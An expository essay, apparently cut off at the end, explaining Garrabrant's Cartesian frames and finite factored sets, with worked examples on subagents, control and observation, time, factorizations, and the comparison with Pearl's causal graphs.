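Garrabrant and colleagues hope that treating a team as an agent will help with the old question of whether rational people can form an irrational group and irrational people a rational one. Some earlier work counts a group as rational if all its members succeed, which gives the group no options of its own. In Arrow's theorem on combining individual preferences, the group and its members rank the same alternatives. In a frame, the team's options can differ from any member's, and once we give the team its own utilities, we can hold the team and its members to the same standard, such as maximising expected utility.

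By the decomposition theorem, C₀ is a subagent of C₁ exactly when there is a frame C₂ such that C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂ and C₂ is an additive subagent of C₁. If C₀ is a subagent of C₁, the currying definition provides a game Z whose outcomes are options of C₁. Removing from C₁ any options that never come up in Z gives a frame C₂. This frame has the same environment as C₁ and a subset of its options, so it is an additive subagent of C₁. Every option of C₂ is a possible outcome of Z, as the currying definition of a multiplicative subagent requires. The converse holds because multiplicative and additive subagents are both subagents, and a subagent of a subagent is a subagent.

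A company that drops a product and leaves its sales department to sell the rest illustrates both steps. The smaller company is an additive subagent of the original, and the sales department is one member of the smaller company. The theorem guarantees that some such breakdown exists, though it won't always be as natural as this one.

Despite its name, a subagent isn't always weaker than the agent it is a subagent of. Suppose that Ana and Ben care only about the food, and that Ana can order curry, order pizza or let Ben decide. Her frame has three rows, one for each of her options, and two columns, one for each choice Ben might make. She is a subagent of the team, which chooses curry or pizza. But if she commits to ordering the food herself, the two columns become identical and her frame reduces to the team's. So the team's frame is also a subagent of hers, even though the two frames aren't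 equivalent.

### Committing, assuming, externalizing and internalizing

Four operations build these relationships by editing the matrix. Committing keeps some rows and deletes the others. Assuming does the same to columns, as when the driver takes it for granted that it won't rain. It equals transposing the matrix, committing and transposing back. (Assuming that Newcomb's predictor is accurate is less simple, because accuracy is not one of the full-or-empty columns.)

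An agent can also commit to an event instead of a list of options, by keeping only the rows that guarantee it. If the driver commits to a result of at least 5, she gives up the seaside road, because it gives her a 1 in rain. She can't commit to exactly 7, because no road guarantees it and the operation would leave her with no options.

Externalizing moves part of the agent's choice into the environment. We start with a partition B of the agent's options and hand over the choice between its parts. The remaining agent needs a plan that picks one option from each part, and its new columns pair a part with an old column. Applied to the dinner team, with the four dinners grouped by drink, this gives:

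| | Beer | Cola |
|---|---|---|
| Always curry | curry and beer | curry and cola |
| Always pizza | pizza and beer | pizza and cola |
| Curry with beer, pizza with cola | curry and beer | pizza and cola |
| Pizza with beer, curry with cola | pizza and beer | curry and cola |

This agent has twice as many options as Ana did. It resembles a version of Ana who hears Ben's order before placing her own. If she commits to ordering the same food either way, she becomes the original Ana. A companion operation leaves the choice between parts with the agent and gives the choice within them to the environment. The resulting frame has two rows, beer and cola, and one column for each of the four plans.

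Internalizing works in the opposite direction and absorbs part of the environment into the agent. If we internalize Ben's order in Ana's two-by-two frame, we get back the team with its four options. The absorbed part doesn't have to be able to cooperate, so we could also internalize the weather in the driver's first frame, which has two roads and three kinds of weather. The driver and the weather would then form a single agent with six options.

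### What deleting a row leaves out

Deleting rows captures one part of precommitment, which is that someone who has really bound herself can no longer do certain things. The two matrices show which things those are. They don't show when she bound herself, or that she did it on purpose, since we would delete the same row if a landslide closed the country road.

The deletion also gives her no reason to commit. If the columns and their probabilities stay the same, an agent that picks the best row can't gain by having fewer rows. Agents usually commit because someone else will respond to the commitment.

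The ultimatum game shows what we have to add. Suppose that the second player can bind himself to accept only an offer of 6, or else stay free and accept either offer. Let the columns be policies of the first player, who can see whether he has bound himself. The cells give the second player's points:

| | Always offers 6 | Always offers 3 | Offers 6 if he is bound, otherwise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind himself | 6 | 0 | 6 |
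| Stay free | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The second player gains by binding himself only in the last column, where the first player responds to the commitment. (There is also a fourth policy, which offers 3 if he is bound and 6 otherwise. Against it, he loses all 6 points by binding himself.) To represent the reason for the commitment, we had to make committing a separate option and include the first player's knowledge in the columns.

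The sum of two frames has the same problem. *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors* introduces versions of the sum and the tensor that can leave out spurious columns, and motivates them with a prisoner's dilemma between Alice and Bob. If both can cooperate or defect, Alice's frame has two columns. The sum of the frames for an Alice committed to cooperating and an Alice committed to defecting has four, because Bob may treat the two Alices differently. The two extra columns are possible replies and should stay if Bob can see Alice's commitment, but they are spurious and should be removed if he chooses without knowing which Alice he faces. Whoever builds the frame therefore has to know whether Bob can see the commitment.

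An agent can also convince others that it is bound when it isn't. Their replies may then change although no row has disappeared.

### Frames and boundaries

Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames* (late 2022), partly a response to posts by the researcher Andrew Critch, compares two ways of drawing the line between agent and environment. A boundary sorts the objects in the world into those inside the agent and those outside. A frame, in the narrower sense used there, splits the possible states of the world into two independent components, so that S = A × E.

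Every boundary between agent and environment gives a frame, but some frames don't come from any boundary. In a world of two lamps, each on or off, putting one lamp inside the agent and the other outside gives a frame, because the states of the two lamps together fix the state of the world. But we could also let A record whether the lamps match and E whether the left one is on. These can also vary independently and together fix the state of the world, yet no way of dividing the lamps between agent and environment gives this frame.

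Garrabrant usually prefers frames because he doubts that the world comes divided into the right objects. We can point to an animal's atoms, but we can't point in the same way to the atoms of a gene, an algorithm or an organism that its environment is predicting. He also allows for a thick boundary, which is part of both the agent and the environment. With three lamps in a row, each on or off, the agent might include the left and middle lamps and the environment the middle and right ones. Each side has four states, but only 8 of the 16 pairs are possible because both sides include the middle lamp. Once we fix that lamp's state, the outer lamps can vary freely.

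He also says there that he used to see finite factored sets largely as a search for "the one true underlying factorization", but now thinks that things won't be that simple, since we may need several frames with no single underlying factorization. Even so, when a commenter proposed renaming Cartesian frames "Cartesian factorizations", he declined, partly because he cared more about developing factored sets than frames.

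## Control, observation and time in Cartesian frames

The pattern of rows in the ultimatum game's matrix was evidence that the second player hears the offer before replying. Garrabrant uses patterns like this to define what an agent can control and observe, so both depend only on which worlds are in which cells.

### Control

An event is a set S of worlds, such as the worlds in which it rains. For a frame C = (A, E, ·):

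- S is ensurable if there is an option a such that a · e is in S for every e in E. One row then lies entirely inside S.
- S is preventable if there is an option a such that a · e is outside S for every e in E.
- S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* illustrates this with an agent who decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather. There are four worlds, and "ur" is the one with an umbrella and rain:

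| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

She controls whether she has an umbrella, because one row lies inside {ur, us} and the other outside it. She doesn't control the rain. She can ensure that the statement "she has an umbrella or it rains" is true, but she can't ensure that it's false, since it may rain when she has left the umbrella at home.

Controllable events are the counterpart of outputs in older models of agents, but they also include the consequences of the agent's actions. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the example of a speaker who may control both the way she moves her mouth and the words she produces, so we needn't decide which of these is her output.

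These definitions also give a more precise meaning to the claim that one agent is "at least as strong" as another. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) proves that if there is a morphism from C to D, D's agent can ensure every event that C's agent can. There are morphisms in both directions between the driver's first frame and the tiny frame that contained only a 5, so their agents can ensure the same events, namely those that include a result of 5.

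### Observation

An event S is observable if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent has an option a such that, for every e in E,

- a · e = a₀ · e if a · e is in S, and
- a · e = a₁ · e if a · e is not in S.

The option a follows the instruction "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁".

Rain isn't observable in the matrix above. If a₀ is carrying the umbrella and a₁ is leaving it, the conditional option would have to produce ur in rain and ns in sun, and neither row does. Now suppose that she looks out of the window before deciding:

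| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only in rain | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only in sun | nr | us |

For any entry in the rain column and any entry in the sun column, some row contains both, so rain is observable. She has also gained some control, because she can now decide whether the event {ur, ns} happens, meaning that her umbrella matches the weather.

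The definition of observability requires that she can carry out every conditional plan. If we delete the last row, she can still take the umbrella exactly when it rains, but she can no longer take it exactly when it doesn't, so rain stops being observable.

In Cartesian frames, "observe" also departs from its ordinary meaning. An agent with only one option can observe every event, because "if S, do a; otherwise, do a" is just a. An agent who picks the world, with a row for each world and a single column, can observe only events that are certain or impossible. Garrabrant accepts that this may seem backwards. His framework concerns choices, and its closest equivalent to an input is whatever an agent can make its choices depend on.

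A third umbrella matrix adds a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent's birth, so all four rows contain the same world, m, in that column. The meteor counts as observable, although there is nobody to observe it, because every conditional plan gives m in that column. The agent also no longer controls anything, because she can't prevent an event that includes m or ensure one that excludes it. Assuming that there is no meteor deletes the column and restores her control.

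Giving an agent more options never reduces what it controls, but it can make an event unobservable. Someone whose only option is to carry an umbrella trivially observes rain. If she can also leave it at home, we get the first matrix, in which she can't observe rain.

### Why no event is both

If E is not empty, no event is both controllable and observable. The proof has two steps.

If S is observable, each column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it. Suppose some column e has a₀ · e outside S and a₁ · e inside it. Since S is observable, some option a follows "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁". If a · e is in S, it equals a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, it equals a₁ · e, which is in S. Both cases are contradictory, so no such column exists.

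Second, if S is controllable, one option gives a world in S in every column and another gives a world outside S in every column. Since E is not empty, there is at least one column, and it contains worlds of both kinds. So S can't be observable.

Suppose the umbrella carrier could see, before choosing, whether she was going to carry her umbrella. She could then plan to carry it exactly when she saw that she wouldn't. Shah compares the contradiction to the sentence "this sentence is false". No row could represent that plan, so giving her more options wouldn't help. This matters for problems such as transparent Newcomb, where an agent sees something that depends on a prediction of its choice.

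The column condition is necessary for observability but not sufficient. In the first umbrella matrix, the column determines whether it rains, but rain isn't observable because the conditional rows are missing.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes the theorem as a hint of an arrow of time, since whatever an agent can observe must come before whatever it controls. It is only a hint, because the order is relative to one agent and one frame, and it leaves out many events. In the first matrix, for example, rain is neither controllable nor observable.

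### Three of the eight definitions

Garrabrant later gave eight equivalent definitions of observability. They apply to a finite partition V = {S₁, …, Sₙ}, so they cover questions with more than two answers. One definition requires every part of V to be an observable event.

The conditional-policies definition extends the if-then test. For every function f from V to A, which assigns an option to each part, the agent must have an option a such that a · e = f(Sᵢ) · e whenever a · e lies in Sᵢ. The second umbrella matrix has two parts, rain and sun, and four options, so there are sixteen functions, each of which amounts to one of the four rows. For example, "in rain, follow 'umbrella only in sun', and in sun, follow 'umbrella only in rain'" amounts to never carrying an umbrella.

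The additive definition uses the product of frames, in which the environment decides which of several games the agent plays. V is observable if C is biextensionally equivalent to C₁ & … & Cₙ, where all the worlds in Cᵢ belong to Sᵢ. For the umbrella carrier, one frame has only the rain column and the other only the sun column, with two rows each. Their product has four rows, one for each pair of choices, and matches the second matrix. The first matrix splits into the same two frames but has only two rows, so it does not match their product and does not meet the definition.

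Garrabrant also uses the additive definition to prove the theorem a second way. If an agent can observe S, its frame splits into a part with worlds in S and a part with worlds outside S. If the agent can also ensure S, the second part can't have any columns, because the option that ensures S would have to produce a world in S in each of them. If it can also prevent S, the first part can't have any columns either, so the whole frame has no environments.

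The multiplicative definition treats the agent as a team. V is observable if C is equivalent to a tensor C₁ ⊗ … ⊗ Cₙ in which each Cᵢ's agent is powerless outside Sᵢ. This means that if any of its options leads to a world outside Sᵢ in some column, all its options lead to that same world. In the umbrella case, one member of the team decides what to do in rain and has no effect in sun:

| | Rain | Sun, with umbrella | Sun, no umbrella |
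|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella if it rains | ur | us | ns |
| No umbrella if it rains | nr | us | ns |

The other member decides what to do in sun, and together they have the four options of the original agent.

(A further pair of definitions gives the agent control of V and then takes it away again. V is observable if this restores the original frame, apart from the special case of an agent with no options.)

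The additive and multiplicative definitions agree about which partitions an agent can observe, but they suggest different accounts of what happens when it observes one. In the additive version, each smaller agent is promised that the world lies in its own part, so it can ignore the other worlds. Garrabrant calls this updateful. In the multiplicative version, the other worlds remain, and each smaller agent is promised only that its choices make no difference there. He calls this updateless, a term decision theorists use for choosing a policy by its results over all worlds, including those that an observation seems to rule out. He prefers the updateless version because it handles approximate observation better. An agent may have a tiny effect on worlds in which it doesn't make the observation, and we can describe that effect without pretending those worlds don't exist. The definitions can't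 settle this preference, because they are equivalent only where observation is exact. How much the ruled-out worlds should count is the central issue in counterfactual mugging.

### Corrections from readers

Several of the original statements needed correction. Garrabrant had claimed that the agent of a sum C ⊕ D controls exactly the events that C's agent or D's agent controls. In a comment, Ramana Kumar gave a counterexample with two worlds, which we can think of as a door being open or closed. One agent can ensure only that the door is open, and the other only that it is closed, so neither controls whether it is open. The agent of the sum does control this, because it can choose which of the two agents to be. Garrabrant deleted the claim and explained that early versions of the theory dealt only with ensurable events, for which the corresponding rule usually holds.

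Some of the eight definitions had problems in edge cases. One failed if there were no possible worlds, so Garrabrant ruled out that case. A reader also found that the multiplicative definitions disagreed with the others for an agent with no options, and confirmed that an explicit exception would fix this. Merging duplicate rows and columns at the start of the equivalence proof closed another gap. The theorem about control and observation needed no correction. In the transcript of Garrabrant's 2021 talk on factored sets, Kumar mentions that he had formalised Cartesian frames in higher-order logic, a language precise enough for a computer to check proofs.

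### Acting over time

A row can represent a long course of action. *Time in Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant's last post in the series, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating is a single option that means pushing a button every day for five years. But the matrix wouldn't show anything the agent learned along the way. If the options cover a calendar year, the only observable events are those the agent can take into account from the start of the year.

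The post's main example has two players, Yosef and Zoe, who choose a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third, and each knows the earlier digits. A world is a complete number. Yosef's rows specify his first digit and a rule for his third, while the columns are Zoe's rules for the second:

| | Zoe: 0 | Zoe: 1 | Zoe copies the first | Zoe reverses the first |
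|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copy Zoe | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then reverse Zoe | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1, then copy Zoe | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| 1, then reverse Zoe | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

The second digit, which Zoe picks, isn't observable in this frame, even though Yosef knows it when he picks the third. He can use it to choose the third digit but not the first. In the third column, Zoe's digit depends on Yosef's first digit, so the column contains numbers with both values of the second digit.

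Garrabrant's solution is to externalize the first digit, which moves that choice into the environment. The remaining agent is the Yosef who chooses the third digit. After we merge duplicates, this frame has four columns, one for each possible pair of first and second digits, and sixteen rows, one for each way of choosing the third digit based on that pair. The second digit is observable in this frame. In general, a partition V is observable after time T if it is observable in the frame obtained by externalizing T.

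T is itself a partition. If worlds are complete histories, each moment groups together the histories that agree up to then, and later moments give finer partitions. A sequence of ever finer partitions therefore gives a sequence of frames, each for the agent from one moment onwards. Each later agent is a multiplicative subagent of the earlier ones. Garrabrant proves that along any such sequence, the agent never gains controllable events and never loses observable ones. For Yosef, we can count them. There are eight worlds and so 256 events, including the impossible event and the certain one:

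| | Controllable | Observable |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 162 | 2 |
| After the first digit | 16 | 16 |
| After all three digits | 0 | 256 |

The first digit itself moves from the first list to the second. Garrabrant describes time as "a sort of ritual" in which the agent gives up control in exchange for the ability to condition its choices on the world.

The result is attractive, but it doesn't derive time from the matrix. Whoever builds the model supplies the sequence of partitions, and the proof works for any sequence in which each partition refines the one before. If we revealed Yosef and Zoe's digits in reverse order, control would still never grow and observation would still never shrink, so we can't use the theorem to determine which sequence is the real one.

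### Partial observation from coarser worlds

Describing the worlds in less detail can also make something observable. Suppose the umbrella carrier decides the night before whether to pack a book, and decides about the umbrella in the morning, after looking outside. If the worlds include whether she packed the book, rain isn't observable, because she can't choose to pack the book only if it rains. If we drop the book from the description, we get back the four-row umbrella matrix, and rain is observable.

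Garrabrant thought this resembled learning something at a particular time and suggested that one definition might cover both. A reader of *Time in Cartesian Frames* offered some evidence against this. Externalizing leaves the same worlds in the matrix, while coarsening can change which worlds appear, so externalizing can't always reproduce a coarsened frame. A broader definition could still cover both cases, but the two operations can give different results. If we drop the first digit from Yosef's worlds, the second digit still isn't observable, because Zoe may have copied the digit we dropped. Externalizing the first digit makes the second observable because it fixes what Zoe is responding to.

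### Garrabrant's doubts

In a comment on the final post, Garrabrant wrote that much of what he wanted from Cartesian frames had to do with time, and that he had "only really touched the surface of that". At that point he preferred the post's treatment of time, but he wasn't sure of it. He sketched an alternative that starts from pairs of partitions (U, V) for which some subagent could choose U while observing V. A more detailed V may require a less detailed U, and he thought the limit of this trade-off looked a lot like time. This version would derive temporal order from the agent's abilities instead of assuming a sequence of moments, but he left it as a suggestion.

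He also called Cartesian frames "a very updateless ontology". As time passes in his model, the partitions separate possible worlds but never delete any, so the worlds that didn't happen stay in the matrix. He considers this better motivated than the updateful alternative, in which the set of worlds shrinks. However, this approach is awkward for logical uncertainty, because worlds with a wrong digit of π were never possible.

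The agent simulates predictor problem raises a related difficulty. As Garrabrant describes it, the agent receives a proof that it will take a certain action and then has to choose, but its choice determines whether it receives the proof at all. He wants to treat the agent's decision about how to respond to the proof as earlier than the proof, in what he calls logical time, even though the agent reads the proof first. The full proof then can't be a true input. He hoped that frames would be a step towards a notion of input that comes in degrees, but the definition of observability is all or nothing.

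By June 2021 Garrabrant was working on finite factored sets. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an interview with Daniel Filan, he recalled that he had wanted to derive time from something simpler and had ended up "unsatisfied" with Cartesian frames. He objected that a frame begins with a function from A × E to W, which he had come to think should be derived too. Writing the function's input as A × E already assumes that we can change the agent's part while leaving the environment's part alone, and the reverse. He wanted to know what conditions a set must meet before we may treat it as a product. Answering this led him to orthogonality in factored sets, where he also derives an order of time. In the transcript of his talk on factored sets, he explains that the set he now factors corresponds to A × E, not to W.

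## Finite factored sets: factors, history and the order of time

In his second framework, Garrabrant starts with a set that has no given product structure and considers the different ways of writing it as a product. He then defines independence and time in terms of the chosen product.

### Factorizations

A partition divides a set into disjoint parts, whose sizes add up to the size of the set. A factorization is the multiplicative counterpart. Garrabrant defines a factorization of a set S as a set B of partitions of S, called factors, each with more than one part. For every way of choosing one part from each factor, exactly one element of S must lie in all the chosen parts.

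The set {0, 1, 2, 3} can be partitioned into small and large numbers, {0, 1} and {2, 3}, or into even and odd numbers, {0, 2} and {1, 3}. These two partitions form a factorization because choosing one part from each always leaves exactly one number in common: small and even gives 0, small and odd gives 1, large and even gives 2, and large and odd gives 3.

We can't add the partition into inner and outer numbers, {1, 2} and {0, 3}, because no number is small, even and inner. Partitions also fail the definition if more than one number has the same combination. For example, if we split the numbers 0 to 4 into {0, 1} and {2, 3, 4}, and also into even and odd, then 2 and 4 have the same combination.

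The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has four factorizations:

- a single factor with four parts, {0}, {1}, {2} and {3};
- small or large, with even or odd;
- small or large, with inner or outer;
- even or odd, with inner or outer.

A four-element set has no other factorizations. Each part of a factor contains one element for every combination of parts from the other factors, so all the parts of a factor have the same size. The numbers of parts in the factors must multiply to 4. That leaves either one factor with four parts or two factors that each split the set into pairs. There are three ways to split four elements into pairs, and any two of them form a factorization.

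A set with a prime number of elements has only the trivial factorization, which has a single factor that separates every element. A set of six has 61 factorizations. One is trivial, and each of the other 60 combines a split into two threes with a split into three pairs. There are ten ways to make the two threes, and for each of them six ways to pair the members of one with the members of the other. *The number of factorizations of an n-element set* (Garrabrant, 2021), an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, gives the count for larger sets, including 1,681 for eight elements and more than 4 × 10²¹ for 24. Mathematicians use the encyclopedia to check whether anyone has studied a sequence before. Garrabrant was surprised to find this one missing, although the numbers that count partitions were among the earliest entries, and he added it in April 2021.

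A finite factored set, written (S, B), consists of a finite set S together with one of its factorizations, B. Garrabrant explained on AXRP that B stands for "basis", because the factors work like coordinates. An x value and a y value together pick out one point on a plane, and we can change either value without changing the other.

### History, orthogonality and before

The history of a partition X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors whose values determine which part of X an element lies in. If we treat X as a question about an unknown element, h(X) contains the factors we need to know to answer it.

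"Smallest" means contained in every other set of factors that determines X. It isn't obvious that such a set exists. For example, we can work out the second bit of a two-bit string from the second bit itself, or from the first bit and whether the two bits are equal. These two sets of variables have no members in common, so neither contains the other.

This can't happen when all the partitions on both lists are factors of one factorization. Suppose C and D are sets of factors that each settle X, and two elements s and t agree on every factor that C and D share. Because B is a factorization, some element u agrees with s on the factors in C and with t on all the others. (Garrabrant calls the function that builds such mixtures a chimera function.) Since u agrees with s on C, it lies in the same part of X as s. It also agrees with t on all of D, because s and t agree on the shared factors, so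 it lies in the same part of X as t. Hence s and t lie in the same part, and the shared factors are enough to settle X.

With finitely many factors, repeating this argument gives the smallest set, but with infinitely many there may not be one. Let S be the set of infinite strings of 0s and 1s, with one factor for each position, and let X be the question of whether a string has finitely many 1s. We can answer X while ignoring any finite number of positions, so no position belongs to every set that is enough to answer it. A smallest set would therefore have to be empty, and the empty set is not enough to answer X.

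Garrabrant uses histories to define two relations:

- X is orthogonal to Y if h(X) and h(Y) have no factor in common.
- X is before Y if h(X) is contained in h(Y), and strictly before Y if h(Y) also contains a factor that h(X) lacks.

His simplest example is the set of two-bit strings, 00, 01, 10 and 11, with two factors: the first bit, and whether the bits are equal. The history of each factor is just that factor, so the two are orthogonal. We need both factors to work out the second bit, so its history contains both. The first bit is therefore strictly before the second.

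Suppose someone tosses one coin to choose the first bit and another to decide whether the second bit will be the same or different. The second bit depends on both tosses.

The same four strings have two other factorizations with two factors, and each gives a different order:

| Factors | History of the first bit | History of the second bit | History of "equal?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit, equal? | first bit | first bit, equal? | equal? |
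| First bit, second bit | first bit | second bit | first bit, second bit |
| Second bit, equal? | second bit, equal? | second bit | equal? |

With the two bits as factors, neither bit is before the other, and both are strictly before the question of whether they are equal. In the last row, the second bit is strictly before the first. With the trivial factorization, every question with more than one possible answer has the same history, so none is strictly before another.

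The strings themselves therefore don't determine an order. Garrabrant gives an example in the comments beneath his talk, a machine with two cells, P and Q, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step P keeps its value, and Q flips if P is 1. One step has four possible runs, and the cells' starting values identify each one. If we use those values as factors, Q's starting value is strictly before its final value, which also depends on P. But the step is reversible, so the final values identify each run too. If we use them as factors instead, Q's final value is strictly before its starting value.

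A factorization expresses a view about which facts are basic and which are derived. Garrabrant connects this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about artificial concepts. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. We could call it "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. If colour and number are the factors, they are strictly before the question "grue or bleen?". If number and "grue or bleen?" are the factors instead, colour is the derived property. The definitions make this disagreement exact, but settling it requires some further reason to prefer one factorization.

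### Time as a closure property

We can also define "before" without mentioning factors. Garrabrant proves that X is before Y exactly when every partition orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X.

One direction holds because if h(X) is contained in h(Y), any history disjoint from h(Y) is also disjoint from h(X). For the other direction, suppose that X is not before Y. Then some factor b belongs to h(X) but not to h(Y). Since b is itself a partition whose history contains only b, it is orthogonal to Y but not to X.

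In the coin story, the factors are the first bit and "equal?". The only question orthogonal to the second bit is the one with a single possible answer, which is orthogonal to every question. Everything orthogonal to the second bit is therefore also orthogonal to the first, so the first bit is before the second. The second bit is not before the first, because "equal?" is orthogonal to the first bit but not to the second.

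In words, X is before Y if anything that carries no information about Y also carries no information about X. Garrabrant argues that this understanding of time makes sense even outside his framework. Within the framework, it is useful because orthogonality is closely connected to statistical independence, which we can look for in data. Since the order depends only on orthogonality, we may be able to infer it from data too.

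The theorem relies on counting every partition as a variable. Suppose we applied the same rule to a causal graph with just two nodes and an arrow from X to Y, and treated nodes without a common ancestor as orthogonal. Neither node would be orthogonal to anything in the graph, so the rule would put each before the other. The graph has no variable for the part of Y that doesn't come from X. In a factored set, every factor is available for this comparison.

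### A time without a clock

"Before" orders questions without giving dates or durations, and it leaves many pairs unordered. Two different questions can each be before the other, so it is not a partial order on questions. For example, the set of two-bit strings has fifteen partitions. If the factors are the first bit and "equal?", twelve of these partitions have both factors in their history, so each of the twelve is before the other eleven. If we group together questions with the same history, the groups do form a partial order. With two factors there are four groups, one for each subset of the factors.

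No question with more than one possible answer is strictly before a factor. Garrabrant compares factors to prime numbers, which have no divisors between themselves and 1. The history of a question is then like the list of primes that divide a number.

His larger example is Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A fixed rule determines a cell's next state from its own present state and those of its eight neighbours. Garrabrant takes S to be the set of all runs that start from an n × n board, with one factor for each starting cell. Whether a particular cell is alive after one step has a history of nine starting cells, and after two steps, 25. One cell's state is before another's if the square of starting cells in its history lies inside the other's square. He compares these squares to past light cones in physics, the regions from which a signal could have reached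 a given event.

For single cells, then, the order mostly agrees with the steps of the game. But Garrabrant notes in a comment that the entire grid has a full history at every step, so the board at the start and the board five steps later each count as before the other. His order distinguishes them only when we compare smaller pieces of the grid.

A coarser partition is never later than a finer one, since any factors that determine the finer partition also determine the coarser one. For example, "Does she have an umbrella?" is a coarser question than "Which umbrella does she have?", so it can't be later. Garrabrant hopes to use this to remove loops from models of decision-making. A chess player's expectation of what will follow a move influences the move, and the move influences what follows, so using one variable for both the expectation and the outcome creates a loop. If the expectation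 is instead a coarser version of the outcome, it can come before the decision while the detailed outcome comes after it.

But this works only if the expectation is accurate, at least at its own level of detail. An expectation that could be wrong is not a function of what actually happens, so it isn't a coarser version of what happens, and the rule no longer guarantees that the expectation comes first. When Filan objected on AXRP that guesses can be wrong, Garrabrant agreed, but replied that determinism is still useful in high-level models, where we ignore most of the ways two things could fail to match.

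The same feature led to the most searching objection in the comments on his talk. Suppose there are ten envelopes with numbers inside, and consider three stories:

- Alice looks in three envelopes, and Bob looks in all ten.
- Alice looks in three envelopes and tells Bob, who looks in the other seven.
- Bob looks in all ten envelopes and tells Alice what is in three of them.

With the envelopes as factors, what Alice knows is strictly before what Bob knows in every story, even though in the last story she learns it from Bob. The commenter, cousin_it, suggested that the relation looks more like depending on fewer basic facts than like causation.

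Garrabrant partly agreed, and said this was part of why he speaks of time instead of causality. In his view, a person's knowledge, treated as a variable, is only its information content. Another commenter pointed out that the stories assume Bob can't misreport. If we add worlds in which his message to Alice gets garbled, the history of what she believes gains an extra factor. What Bob knows about the three envelopes is now strictly before what Alice believes, as we would expect. A factored set can therefore represent who told whom, but only if it includes worlds in which the communication fails.

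In a further variant, Alice also looks in a private envelope. Her knowledge isn't before Bob's, because the private envelope isn't in the history of his knowledge. If she then forgets what was in it, her knowledge is before his, and cousin_it joked that she had travelled back in time. Garrabrant replied that her knowledge with the private envelope and her knowledge without it are different variables. This is consistent, but it means that we can't read "before" as describing when something happened to Alice.

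The relation can also differ from physical time when nobody forgets anything. Chris van Merwijk, commenting on Garrabrant's post, considered a physical system whose laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, and took its state at time 0 as the factors. Events then get later as we move away from time 0 in either direction, so even events in its physical past count as later than it. He also considered a computer that calculates an output from an input. If we include only worlds in which the computer works correctly, the output is a function of the input, so the output is before the input. As with the envelopes, he expected this oddity to disappear once we allow worlds in which the computer fails.

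### Ancestors without arrows

Garrabrant designed these notions as counterparts of those in Pearl's causal graphs. "Before" corresponds to "is an ancestor of", and "orthogonal to" corresponds to "has no common ancestor with".

We can turn a causal graph into a factored set by giving each node its own factor, which contains whatever goes into the node's value besides its parents. The nodes themselves can't serve as the factors, because nodes joined by an arrow may be correlated, while factors have to be free to vary independently. If there is an arrow from X to Y, for example, one factor determines X, and a second factor, together with X, determines Y. The history of X then has one factor and the history of Y has two. In a larger graph, as long as every arrow makes some difference, a node's history consists of its own factor and those of its ancestors. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant,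 Wache and colleagues, 2024) restates the theory in the vocabulary of probability, with "background variables" in place of factors, and shows how to build a model of this kind from any causal graph.

The translation loses the arrows. Suppose A influences B and B influences C. Their histories contain one, two and three factors, and each history is contained in the next. Adding a direct arrow from A to C doesn't change the histories, so we can tell from them that A is an ancestor of C, but not whether it is also a parent. Garrabrant regards this as an advantage for describing continuous time, where there is always another moment between a cause and its effect and so no obvious parent. To describe it, the theory would first have to cover infinitely many factors.

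In exchange, a factored set can include variables that are functions of one another. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a gas, whose temperature is a function of its particles' kinetic energies. If we put the energies, the temperature and something that depends on the temperature into one graph, we generally can't draw the arrows so that the graph matches all the independences among them. In a factored set with the energies as factors, the temperature is another partition. Its history contains every particle's energy, so each single energy is strictly before it. The complete list of energies has the same history as the temperature, so each is before the other.

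A graph can also contain two nodes that always have the same value, and it can matter which of them has an arrow to a third node. In a factored set, two such variables are the same partition, so the model cannot distinguish them. On AXRP, Garrabrant called this attitude "variable non-realism" and suggested that it was his deepest disagreement with Pearl. The envelope stories show its drawback, because when every report is accurate, the model cannot represent the direction of the report.

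### Cartesian frames as two-factor models

The factors don't have to be visible in the worlds we want to describe. Garrabrant defines a model of a set W of worlds as a finite factored set (S, B) together with a function from S to W. The function may send several elements of S to the same world. We can turn any question about W into a question about S by applying the function first, so every question about W has a history.

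A model with exactly two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame over W, except that neither factor is labelled as the agent. The parts of one factor are the rows, the parts of the other are the columns, and the function gives the entry in each cell. Because the definition doesn't mark either factor as a choice, a frame and its dual, which swaps rows and columns, give the same two-factor model.

The umbrella carrier who looks out of the window has four policies, and there are two kinds of weather, so S has eight elements, which lead to four worlds. The history of whether it rains contains only the weather. The history of whether she carries an umbrella contains both her policy and the weather, because under two of her policies carrying it depends on the weather. Rain is therefore strictly before the umbrella. If she doesn't look outside and can only choose to carry the umbrella or not, the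 umbrella's history contains only her choice, and the two questions are orthogonal. The Cartesian frames for the two cases already contained this difference, but the definition of a frame included no notion of time to express it.

With two factors, though, we can put at most two questions in a strict order, leaving aside the question with only one possible answer. Yosef and Zoe's three-digit number needs a third factor. We can split each of Yosef's options into its two components, a first digit and a rule for responding to Zoe, and let Zoe's rule be the remaining factor. The model then has 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 elements, one for each cell of the original matrix. The histories of the digits are:

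- first digit: Yosef's first choice;
- second digit: Yosef's first choice and Zoe's rule;
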